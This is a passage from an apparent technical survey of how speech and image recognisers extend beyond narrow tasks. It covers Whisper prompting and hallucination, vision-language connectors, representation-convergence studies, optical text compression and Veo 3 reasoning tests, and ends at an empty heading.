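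### An encoder, a decoder and a row of markers

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). About 438,000 hours were English speech with English text, and 117,000 were speech in 96 other languages with text in the same language. The remaining 125,000 were non-English speech with English text, which gave the model its translation examples.

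The network has two halves, both transformers. The encoder receives 30 seconds of sound as a chart of how strong each of 80 frequency bands is at each moment, and turns it into features. The decoder then writes the text one piece at a time, a piece being a word or part of one. For a recording a, encoder features E(a) and a prompt c, the probability of a text y is

$$p(y \mid a, c) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, E(a), c)$$

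Unlike a CTC model, the decoder uses all its previous output to predict each token, as a language model does. Radford and colleagues call it an "audio-conditional language model".

The prompt c is mostly a short sequence of markers. One gives the language, out of 99, and the next selects transcription or translation. If the user doesn't supply the language, the model predicts it. An optional slot before the markers holds the text of the previous 30 seconds, which can help with unclear words. The markers are necessary because one recording has several correct outputs. A French recording should produce French text after the "transcribe" marker and English text after the "translate" marker.

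The decoder also learned habits that have little to do with sound. Early versions often wrote down a plausible but nearly always wrong name for the speaker, because many of the training transcripts included speakers' names. The developers removed the habit with a little more training on transcripts without names.

Learning to transcribe speech did not automatically enable Whisper to translate it into English. Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized versions of the model on samples of the data. They measured transcription by word error rate, which is the character error rate applied to whole words, and translation by BLEU, which compares the word sequences in a translation with those in a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

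| Hours of training audio | Word error rate, English speech | BLEU, translation into English |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 0.2 |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 1.7 |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 7.9 |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 13.9 |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 19.2 |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 24.8 |

Trained on 6,811 hours of audio, the model transcribed English fairly well but could hardly translate, although its training sample presumably included more than 1,000 hours of translation examples.

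### New combinations of markers

In *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Peng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested Whisper on three tasks it was not built for.

The most surprising result was translation out of English. Whisper was trained to translate only into English, so prompting it with the Russian marker and the "translate" marker produces only English. Peng and colleagues instead combined the Russian marker with the "transcribe" marker, which in effect labels the English recording as Russian speech and asks for a transcript. Whisper often responded with a Russian translation. The researchers also restricted the decoder to Cyrillic characters or, for German and French, to the most common word pieces of that language.

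They got the idea from mistakes in their second task, transcribing conversations that mix Mandarin and English. When a speaker used the English word "research" in a Mandarin sentence, Whisper wrote the Chinese word instead. Giving Whisper both language markers in a row, a prompt that was not in its training data, reduced such errors.

The third task was transcribing instructional videos with help from the picture. CLIP, an image model, compared three frames of each video with a list of about 10,000 object names, and the researchers put the best matches into Whisper's slot for previous text. Whisper received these names but no images, and treated words such as "yogurt" as likely to come up.

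| Task | Measure | Default prompt | New prompt | Best earlier system trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speech to Russian text | BLEU, higher is better | 8.8 | 12.8 | 20.0 |
| English speech to German text | BLEU, higher is better | 0.4 | 18.1 | 32.4 |
| English speech to French text | BLEU, higher is better | 0.8 | 13.1 | 23.1 |
| Mandarin and English mixed, Chinese speakers | error rate, lower is better | 22.8% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
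| Mandarin and English mixed, Singaporean and Malaysian speakers | error rate, lower is better | 38.2% | 32.7% | 16.6% |
| Instructional videos | error rate, lower is better | 8.35% | 7.60% | 11.28% |

Peng and colleagues summarise the gains as 9% for the videos, 19% for mixed speech (on a validation set) and 45% for translation into Russian. These percentages depend heavily on how badly the default did. Translation into German started from almost nothing and improved far more than translation into Russian, yet it still scored little more than half as well as the best trained system. The 9% applies to one medium-sized, English-only model. The object names made the three largest multilingual models worse, and the newest of those had a lower error rate with sound alone (7.16%) than the medium model had with the pictures.

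Whisper may also have had some practice at translating out of English. Radford and colleagues sorted their data with software that detected the spoken language, sometimes wrongly. Most of the 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh speech with English translations were really English speech with English captions. If the software also mistook some English recordings with Russian subtitles for Russian speech, these went into training as Russian transcription, which is the output the new prompt is meant to produce. Peng and colleagues assume that no such examples existed. Their explanation is that words with similar meanings in different languages lie close together inside the model.

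### Naming sounds and answering questions

Peng and colleagues' tasks all involve writing down what somebody said. *Investigating the Emergent Audio Classification Ability of ASR Foundation Models* (Ma, Liusie and colleagues, 2023) moved further from transcription by prompting the frozen model to identify the kind of sound in a recording.

They did not let Whisper write freely. For each possible answer ω they put the label into a sentence t(ω), such as "This is a sound of dog barking", and computed how probable the decoder found that sentence given the recording s. The scores then become probabilities:

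$$\tilde{P}(\omega_k \mid s) = \frac{P(t(\omega_k) \mid s)}{\sum_j P(t(\omega_j) \mid s)}$$

The decoder assigns higher probabilities to some sentences than others regardless of the recording, and in one emotion test it answered "sad" most of the time. The researchers corrected this by weighting the answers so that each had the same average probability over the test recordings. For example, suppose the only answers are "sad" and "happy", and the raw probability of "sad" is 90% for one clip and 80% for another. Multiplying the probability of "happy" by 6 and rescaling lowers these to 60% and 40%, so the second clip is now classified as happy. The method needs no labels, but it needs a batch of recordings and assumes that the answers are about equally common in it.

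The table compares the largest Whisper model with CLAP, a model trained to match sounds with written descriptions, and with MMS, another large speech recogniser. The figures for MMS include the same correction.

| Test | Guessing | CLAP | Whisper, raw | Whisper, corrected | MMS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 environmental sounds | 2.0% | 82.6% | 38.9% | 65.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 city sounds | 10.0% | 73.2% | 50.5% | 60.4% | 10.9% |
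| 15 kinds of place | 6.7% | 29.6% | 7.7% | 26.0% | 7.6% |
| 6 vocal sounds | 16.7% | 49.4% | 60.1% | 84.9% | 11.5% |
| 8 emotions (RAVDESS) | 12.5% | 16.0% | 15.1% | 41.7% | 12.2% |
| 6 emotions (CREMA-D) | 16.7% | 17.8% | 20.2% | 28.8% | 17.2% |
| 10 music genres | 10.0% | 25.2% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 10.5% |
| Number of speakers, 0 to 10 | 9.1% | 17.9% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| Average | 10.4% | 39.0% | 30.0% | 48.2% | 10.5% |

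Without the correction, CLAP beats Whisper by 9 points. A weaker correction, which needs no batch and uses the model's scores for the answers on silence or noise, brought Whisper to about 35%. Results also varied with the wording of the question, from 21% to 42% on the first emotion test.

MMS is a useful control because it is also a large multilingual recogniser, yet it did no better than chance. Ma and colleagues suspect it failed because it uses CTC without a language-model decoder, and CTC would have to align a sentence about a barking dog with the barking itself. However, the two recognisers also learned from different data. MMS got its transcribed speech from readings of the New Testament, which don't include such sounds, while Whisper learned from internet captions, which sometimes describe them. When Whisper large-v3 hears no speech, it often writes applause markers or imitations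 of animal noises, according to a 2025 study that *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises. Whisper therefore probably learned part of the new skill while training to transcribe.

To test question answering, Ma and colleagues put a written question where Whisper normally receives the previous text, then compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". On 1,109 questions about short recordings, selected because three people had all given the same answer, Whisper was right 64.0% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have scored 61.7%, or about 25 fewer correct answers. A small network trained on this dataset scored 73.1%. Whisper's "no" answers were somewhat informative, since 61% of them were right although only 38% of the questions had that answer. This ability is weak, and it covers only questions with two possible answers.

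### Why Whisper stretches further than a fingerprint matcher

Whisper's decoder gives some probability to every possible text, including the Russian translation of an English sentence. A prompt only has to make that translation more likely than the alternatives. A fingerprint matcher only returns a score, so no prompt could make it produce a sentence.

Whisper was also trained on several tasks at once. Because the same recording could require French or English text, the network had to represent what was said at least partly separately from what to do with it. Peng and colleagues could then combine a language and a task that were never paired in training. Fingerprint matching is a single task, so a system trained only for that has nothing to recombine in this way.

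Recognising speech also depends more on knowledge of language than recognising clear print does. Text recognisers learn spelling where letter shapes are ambiguous, and speech contains a lot of ambiguity. "Their" and "there" sound the same, so a recogniser can only choose between them by using the rest of the sentence. Translation requires even more knowledge of language, because the words change and often their order does too. Radford and colleagues suspect that the decoder's knowledge of language explains part of Whisper's reliability on unfamiliar recordings, but say they cannot tell how much comes from the encoder and how much from the decoder.

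If a speech recogniser's encoder represents meaning, an English sentence and its Chinese translation should produce similar features. An earlier study found that Whisper's features could be used to pick out the right translation of a spoken sentence up to 80% of the time for pairs such as English and French. Those matches could come from similar sounds rather than shared meaning, since translations share names and borrowed words. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about taking a "boda-boda" around Goma, where both words appear in the English, Italian and Chinese versions.

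They compared two recordings X and Y by finding, for each moment x of one, the most similar moment y of the other:

$$R = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_{y \in Y} x^{\mathsf T} y, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} x^{\mathsf T} y$$

The similarity of two recordings is 2PR/(P + R), which doesn't depend on word order. To keep words that sound alike from helping, the researchers paired English, French and German with Chinese and Japanese, and removed sentences with proper names, Japanese loanwords or similar-sounding units of measurement. This left 67 to 108 sentences for each pair of languages. Finding the right translation became harder, but the success rate stayed far above chance in the last layers of Whisper's encoder, so the encoder represents meaning to some extent.

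Shim and colleagues then tested which part of the training was responsible. Whisper's training data are not public, so they used two smaller open models of the same type, nearly identical except that only one had been trained to translate. That model matched sentences across languages much better than the other, which did so weakly but still above chance. Learning to transcribe many languages therefore teaches a recogniser a little about the meaning they share, and learning to translate teaches it much more.

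This bias toward known languages causes transcription errors. Whisper doesn't officially support Javanese and tends to write Indonesian words when transcribing it. Features from layer 29 of the encoder stay closer to what the speaker said than those from the last layer, 32, and feeding them to the decoder instead lowered the character error rate from 41.3% to 36.1%.

### Text for recordings without speech

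A decoder that can write fluent text will also write it when there is nothing to transcribe. Radford and colleagues reported transcripts unrelated to the recording. On recordings without speech, any text is an error. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on such recordings, and it wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of quiet room noise, 97.0% of 600 clips of music, and 89.9% of 1,168 other sounds without voices. The 2025 study mentioned above found text on only 40.3% of its recordings without speech. These rates depend heavily on the sounds chosen and on what counts as text. Zolkepli notes that differences in what counts as text are enough to make published figures vary more than tenfold.

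Speech recognisers invent words because they weigh the sound against what people usually say, much as text recognisers use likely words to correct a blurred letter. Silence gives no evidence for any particular words, so the output depends on which words the decoder has learned to expect. Over music, it may write "thank you for watching", as captions often do. Inventions are rarer in real speech but can do harm. Koenecke and colleagues, whose 2024 study Zolkepli cites, ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence. They were more common in transcripts of speakers with long pauses, which are common in aphasia.

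To handle silence, OpenAI included some recordings without speech in Whisper's training, along with a "no speech" marker that the model can produce instead of text. The marker's probability alone was not a reliable sign of silence, so Radford and colleagues added rules that also check the decoder's confidence in its text. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program many companies use to run such models, doesn't offer these rules.

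Training Whisper to output nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. One version, fine-tuned for Malay with non-speech sounds mixed in, wrote words on only 16.7% of silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of short spoken phrases, against 69.8% for large-v3. To fix this, Zolkepli collected 40,891 phrases that Whisper tends to invent, generated recordings of them with a speech synthesiser, and fine-tuned on both these recordings and silent clips. The best resulting model wrote words on 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still produced words on 47.8% of real recordings without voices.

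### Speech models built on language models

By 2026, developers who wanted a system to hold a spoken conversation joined an audio network to a full language model instead of relying on a recogniser's own decoder. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations* reports on GPT-Realtime-2, released in May 2026, which works through requests and operates other software while talking with users. It scored 96.6% on Big Bench Audio, a reasoning test, and 48.5% on Audio MultiChallenge, where spoken conversations contain interruptions and corrections and an answer passes only if it meets every requirement. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* explains that GPT-Live-1, which can listen and speak at the same time, hands harder reasoning to other models. OpenAI still sells separate models for live transcription and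 translation.

Whether such systems gain much from hearing the speaker is less clear. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared several of them with a pipeline in which Whisper writes a transcript and a language model answers from it. Where possible, both sides used the same language model, so that differences could not come from one model being better. Ultravox, an open system, behaved almost exactly like its pipeline when sorting spoken news stories by topic. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, and in 81% of those cases the transcript had been correct, so the mistake came from the language model. Removing the information about the words from the systems' internal features ruined their answers.

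On dialogue from the television series *Friends*, Ultravox named the emotion correctly 39.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for a pipeline of Whisper and a different language model, even though processing the voice directly should help a system recognise emotion. Loud background chatter also hurt Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial system, more than it hurt the pipeline. These systems are older than GPT-Realtime-2, and newer ones may use the voice better.

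### The line in European law

When such a system stops being narrow also matters legally. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model presumably counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and says that no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities.

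A large speech recogniser would meet both parts of this test, since transcripts are language. The guidelines therefore make an exception for models that meet the test but can do only a narrow set of tasks competently, and they give transcription as an example. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations specifically to turn speech into text is not a general-purpose model if transcribing is all it does competently. The Commission treats models that only generate speech from text, sharpen images or produce sound effects in the same way. Conversely, a smaller model can count as general-purpose if it is unusually general.

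The examples don't include specific products, so the guidelines don't settle whether Whisper would count. That would depend largely on how "competently" is interpreted. Whisper translates into English well, but it is hardly competent at answering yes-or-no questions. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

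## Recognisers attached to language models

To build a system that can converse about images, developers attach an image recogniser to a language model, as they do with speech recognisers. A small connecting layer converts the recogniser's features into a form that the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. Vision-language models built in this way can caption a photograph or answer questions about a scanned contract. Researchers have frozen, swapped and removed parts of these systems to find out what each part does.

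### From pixels to words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It takes these lists as input, not the letters themselves. It can accept any list of the right length, so features from an image can take the place of words.

*DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes a document reader that divides a page image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 square patches. A first network computes features for the patches, mostly by comparing each one with its neighbours. Two further layers merge the features of nearby patches into 256 lists of numbers. A second network, taken from CLIP, then relates these lists to one another across the whole page. The resulting lists, called vision tokens, go into a language model in place of words, and the model writes out the text of the page.

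The connecting layer can be very small. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe in *See the Text*, it has two layers and combines four neighbouring patches into one vision token. The simplest version is a single table of weights P, which converts each list of features v from the image network into an input e for the language model:

$$e_i = P v_i$$

Engineers train P on captioned pictures so that the language model gives a high probability to each token of the right caption. As in reprogramming, the training signal passes back through a frozen network and changes only the part in front of it. Unlike an ImageNet classifier, which can only choose among 1,000 labels, this frozen network can write any sentence.

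### Image networks trained with and without words

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, used this one-table connector to compare image networks. They connected each one to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights trained only on text. They froze both networks and trained only P. With CLIP's features, P has 3,072 × 4,096 entries, or about 12.6 million weights.

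The image networks differed mainly in how much language their training included. CLIP learned from captions, NF-ResNet-50 learned to sort photographs into named categories, and BEiT learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, without labels.

The caption score in the table is higher when a caption uses informative words that people also used for the same picture. For the question test, the researchers put four worked examples before each question.

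| Image network | What it had learned from | Caption score (COCO photographs) | Questions answered correctly | Animals named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | captions | 54.9 | 40.3% | 59% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | category labels | 36.2 | 39.2% | 43% |
| BEiT | pictures only | 22.3 | 31.7% | 13% |
| BEiT, then fine-tuned | pictures, then category labels | 51.0 | – | – |
| NF-ResNet-50 | nothing (random weights) | 4.8 | 37.4% | 0.4% |
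| None | – | – | 37.0% | – |

BEiT was trained without text, yet the captions GPT-J produced from its features scored more than four times as high as those from a random network. When a caption named the wrong animal, that animal and the correct one shared on average 62% of a list of properties such as claws, stripes or living in the jungle. The figures were 68% for NF-ResNet-50 and 59% for CLIP. BEiT's features therefore let GPT-J identify roughly what sort of animal was in the picture, but seldom the exact animal.

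The fine-tuned BEiT had the same design and first stage of training as BEiT, but further training on category labels raised the caption score from 22.3 to 51.0. Merullo and colleagues also checked whether BEiT's features held the exact categories in a form that P could not translate. They trained simple classifiers directly on the features, and these too did worse with BEiT than with the other two trained networks. So a network can learn a good deal of visual structure from pictures alone, but labels or captions teach it which differences people mark with different words.

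On the question test, GPT-J answered 37.0% correctly without any picture, and CLIP's features added only about three points. BEiT's features lowered the score. With no worked examples in the prompt, CLIP's features made a much larger difference (33.3% against 20.6% with no picture), although even random features raised the score to 25.3%.

Captions can also make the image network look better than it is. If the image features indicate a beach, GPT-J may add a sandcastle because beaches and sandcastles appear together in text. Merullo and colleagues call this runoff. They also note that NF-ResNet-50 supplied two vision tokens per picture and BEiT supplied 196. A shortage of tokens is therefore unlikely to explain BEiT's weaker results.

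Training more of the system brought little improvement. A version that also adjusted the image network and added trainable layers to GPT-J scored slightly higher than the frozen CLIP system on the questions (41.5%) but lower on the captions (47.5).

### What captions teach CLIP

CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, and both produce lists of numbers in a shared space. Contrastive training makes a picture's list more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. If the data include a squirrel and a rabbit on similar lawns, with captions that name the animals, the image network has to represent whatever distinguishes a squirrel from a rabbit to match each picture with the right caption. A network trained to fill in hidden patches of pictures mostly has to learn what fur and grass look like, and those are nearly the same in both pictures.

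CLIP's image network had therefore learned some of the ways people name things before anyone attached it to GPT-J. But its training method rewards only information that pictures and captions share, so it presumably does little to teach the network details that captions rarely mention, such as the path of the ridges in a fingerprint.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A single table of weights can only rescale and recombine features, so its success suggests that the image networks and GPT-J, though trained separately, had arranged things in partly similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this is a general trend, and that networks converge on one statistical model of the world as they grow larger and train on more tasks, whether they learn from images or text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which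 prisoners know objects only by their shadows, which here correspond to pictures and sentences.

They give three reasons. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also worked out what contrastive training leads to in an idealised world. For two observations a and b, the similarity of their features approaches

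$$f(a)^{\mathsf T} f(b) \approx \ln \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c$$

where c is a constant. If gulls turn up near beaches 20 times as often as they do in general, the first term is ln 20, or about 3. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Gulls and beaches then occur together equally often in pictures and in text, so an image network and a text network end up with the same similarities. The assumption is strong, because a real photograph fits many descriptions and a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" fits no particular photograph.

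To measure likeness, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture i they found the ten pictures whose features were most similar, according to an image network, and the ten captions most similar to caption i, according to a language model. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}, \qquad n = 1024,\; k = 10$$

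Huh and colleagues scored the agreement between image networks and language models by comparing the ten nearest neighbours of each picture with those of its caption. If two of the picture's neighbours belong to the same picture-caption pairs as two of the caption's, that item scores 0.2. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong agreement. CLIP's image networks agreed more with language models than did image networks trained without captions. Fine-tuning CLIP to classify photographs, a narrower task, lowered the agreement.

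Huh and colleagues' hypothesis covers only systems trained to do well on many tasks. They accept that a special-purpose system may take shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a cheque reader or a fingerprint matcher to become more like a language model.

### Tests of the hypothesis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the size of a network can inflate similarity scores. Some measures compare the whole arrangement of the features, and these give higher scores to networks with longer lists of features, even if the networks are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. A 24-layer network and a 32-layer one have 768 pairs, and the best of 768 chance results will look better than a typical one.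 Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling which picture went with which caption. After they corrected for this, the convergence on whole-arrangement measures largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the neighbour score. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, a car's nearest neighbours may be the few other vehicles, and both networks will pick them. With millions, the image network may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. In their test, the score for images against text fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Two networks of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The image-text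 score held steady only when the neighbour lists grew in proportion to the collection, which makes the test coarse again.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that agreement with an image network levelled off as the models got better at reasoning tests. More detailed captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute part of that to poor captions. The correlation between the knowledge-test scores of 21 language models and their agreement with an image network was 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test showed no significant correlation. On the better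 captions the image-text score passed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so their result does not address the objection about larger collections.

Other recent work also finds some similarity between image and language networks. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the two share distinctions fine enough to match human judgements. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes an experiment that changes a model's behaviour instead of only comparing features. The researchers took the internal direction that makes a text-only model more likely to produce a given word, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's representation of one region of a picture. The vision-language model then reported a different object in that region. This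 is weaker evidence about image networks that never saw text, because a vision-language model has already learned to connect picture regions with words.

Untrained networks are also a useful control here. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares language models only with one another, reports a similarity of 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. Part of the similarity between trained language models may therefore come from their shared design. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure is sensitive to size, so the figures need some caution.

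Only agreement on broad categories holds up in all these tests. That agreement is enough to explain why a single table of weights could map BEiT's features into GPT-J, and why the captions so often got the kind of animal right but its name wrong.

### Text stored as a picture

Some developers now also use the connection to compress text. Language models need a lot of computation to process long texts, and a picture of a page can take up fewer tokens than its text. Wei and colleagues built DeepSeek-OCR, the document reader described above, to test how much text a vision token can hold. They suggest that a chatbot could store older parts of a conversation as pictures and shrink them over time, so that the text blurs as a memory might.

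The compression rate is the number of text tokens on a page divided by the number of vision tokens that store the page. Wei and colleagues had the system transcribe 100 English pages, using either 64 or 100 vision tokens per page.

| Text tokens on the page | Pages | Compression with 64 vision tokens | Accuracy | Compression with 100 vision tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 10.5× | 96.5% | 6.7× | 98.5% |
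| 700–800 | 28 | 11.8× | 93.8% | 7.5× | 97.3% |
| 800–900 | 28 | 13.2× | 83.8% | 8.5× | 96.8% |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 15.1× | 85.9% | 9.7× | 96.8% |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 16.5× | 79.3% | 10.6× | 91.5% |
| 1,100–1,200 | 8 | 17.7× | 76.4% | 11.3× | 89.8% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 19.7× | 59.1% | 12.6× | 87.1% |

Accuracy stays near 97% up to about tenfold compression and then falls. The often-quoted figure of 60% at twentyfold compression comes from a test on four pages. True accuracy is probably a little higher at every compression level, because some of the counted errors are differences in formatting.

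Much of this accuracy comes from the language model. DeepSeek-OCR, which turned "ayreadl" into "already", can fill in blurred words from its knowledge of English. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* puts its accuracy at about 20% on text where that knowledge doesn't help. Wei and colleagues also say that transcription alone can't show whether stored pictures work as a substitute for text, since a model has to do more with a conversation than copy it out.

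### Reading a page and using it

In *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, Ge (2026) tested that directly on 2,086 multiple-choice questions about 115 long articles. Each model received the articles once as text and once as pictures of that text. Qwen3.8-27B, a vision-language model, answered 92.65% correctly from text and 88.22% from pictures, a difference of about 92 questions. When Ge asked it to transcribe the same pictures, it got 98.7% of the words right.

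The missing 1.3% might have included the decisive words, so Ge searched the model's transcripts for the sentences it had quoted as evidence when reasoning from the text. For questions that the model got right from text but wrong from pictures, it could read 196 of 210 evidence sentences (93.3%) almost fully. For questions that it got right both ways, the share was 94.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

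A second test, on the model Kimi-K3, is stronger because it keeps any transcription errors in place. Ge had the model transcribe every article and then answer from the transcripts. It answered 94.66% correctly, compared with 94.79% from the original text and 92.41% from the pictures. It also reasoned about twice as long with the pictures as with the original text, but for a normal length with the transcripts. The model could therefore recover the words from the pictures, even though it answered less accurately when working from them directly.

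The other three models in the study also did worse from pictures than from text. Ge chose the print size for most of the models based on accuracy on these same questions, which if anything favours the pictures. Larger print narrows the gap. At a size where the pictures saved almost no tokens, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 92.91% from pictures and 93.85% from text.

Other experiments found larger gaps. In *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026), a model answered 55.7% of questions correctly from an image it had just transcribed, 66.4% from its own transcript and 70.8% from the original text. One model in that study reached its best word recognition when letters were 15 pixels high, but needed 24 pixels to reach its best question answering. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports an average gap of 15.2 points between questions given as text and as images across 18 models, although it attributes part of this to misread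 text.

Lack of practice is one plausible cause. Xing and colleagues point out that vision-language models rarely see instructions as pictures during training. A small Qwen2.5-VL model scored 61.9% on a general-knowledge test given as text and 32.3% when the researchers turned the questions into images, though the type was so small that illegibility may explain some of the drop. After light fine-tuning on pictured instructions, it scored 52.5%. The researchers did not change the connecting layer during fine-tuning, and they found that stability depended on this. Averaged over five tests, the tuned model scored 37.8% from images and the original scored 37.3% from text, but the comparison is uneven because the original had no extra training.

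### What the recogniser contributes

Merullo and colleagues kept GPT-J frozen while they compared image networks, so its command of English stayed the same and changing the image network affected only how well GPT-J's sentences matched the picture. In Ge's test, Kimi-K3 did slightly better when its own transcript replaced the pictures, which means that for written pages, everything the image side contributed to the reasoning could be written as text.

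When a recogniser is attached to a language model, the language model therefore supplies most of the ability to use language and reason. If an engineer attached a digit classifier to a language model, the pair could read a handwritten 7 and explain why 7 is prime, but the language model would give the same explanation for a typed 7. The engineer adapts the recogniser, and the language model provides the freedom to take on new tasks afterwards.

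NF-ResNet-50 had learned only to pick category labels and could output nothing else, but its features contained information that supported whole captions. The random network scored 4.8, which shows that this information came from training.

It is also harder to tell what the recogniser and the language model each contribute when developers train them together. Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which OpenAI found that a language model did better on text when it was also trained on images. The image side of such a system may therefore improve the language side, though the language model could already reason without it. A recogniser could be credited with the reasoning only if it reasoned without a language model, which is what researchers attempt with models that have no text component.

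## Models that read and reason in pixels

An image generator can output anything that fits in a picture, such as a path through a maze, a coloured-in object or a written sentence, while a digit classifier can output only ten labels. Whether learning to produce pictures also teaches a network language or reasoning is a separate question, which researchers have studied in several ways.

In *Language Modelling with Pixels*, Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022) trained an early language model, PIXEL, on images of text instead of typed text. They drew about 3.1 billion words of English as strips 16 pixels high, hid a quarter of each strip, and trained the network to fill in the missing pixels. After fine-tuning on labelled sentences, PIXEL identified parts of speech in English slightly less accurately than BERT, a language model trained on nearly the same text (96.7% against 97.2%). In Coptic, whose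 script BERT's vocabulary mostly lacks, PIXEL scored 96.0% and BERT 26.5%. PIXEL needed a new output layer for each such task and could not write a reply. Researchers still use models of this kind, for instance in *Reading Time Modeling with Pixel-Based Language Models* (2026).

### Veo 3 and the mazes

Veo 3, which Google released in 2025, generates an eight-second video from a text instruction and a picture that serves as the first frame. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind got it to do other tasks through prompts alone. They tried 62 tasks twelve times each and measured seven more closely. They argue that video models are on a path to becoming general-purpose systems for vision, as language models became for text.

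In the maze test, the first frame showed a red circle at the start and a green one at the goal, and the prompt asked for the red circle to slide along the white path. A program tracked the red circle frame by frame and rejected any video in which the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

Ten attempts make a large difference to such figures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

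$$1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

which reaches 78% when p is only 14%. The true rate for a single attempt could be well above that if some mazes were easy and others nearly impossible. Allowing ten attempts matters even more where guessing is easy. Veo 3 scored 93% on a test that asked it to line up all the animals in a picture, where a video counted as correct if it showed the right number. There were between one and nine animals, so random guessing would succeed at least once in ten attempts 69% of the time.

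Veo 3's results on other tasks were mixed. It completed visual analogies based on colour or size, but did worse than guessing on reflections and rotations. In a task modelled on Omniglot, it highlighted the matching symbol in 4 of 12 attempts. It often failed on tasks involving writing. It highlighted random letters when asked to find a word in a grid, and produced invented text when asked to solve equations on a blackboard. Its accuracy also depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. It mirrored random coloured patterns correctly 68% of the time with the best of ten prompts and 4% with the worst.

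The system that produced these videos includes a language model that rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the video generator. Wiedemer and colleagues think this rewriter probably solved the small Sudoku puzzles that Veo 3 completed in two thirds of attempts. To check other tasks, they gave the starting pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model that accepts images, and it could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry patterns or a robot navigation task. So the video generator was probably mainly responsible for the results on those three tasks, although the check did not test it without the rewriter.

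### Later tests of video generators

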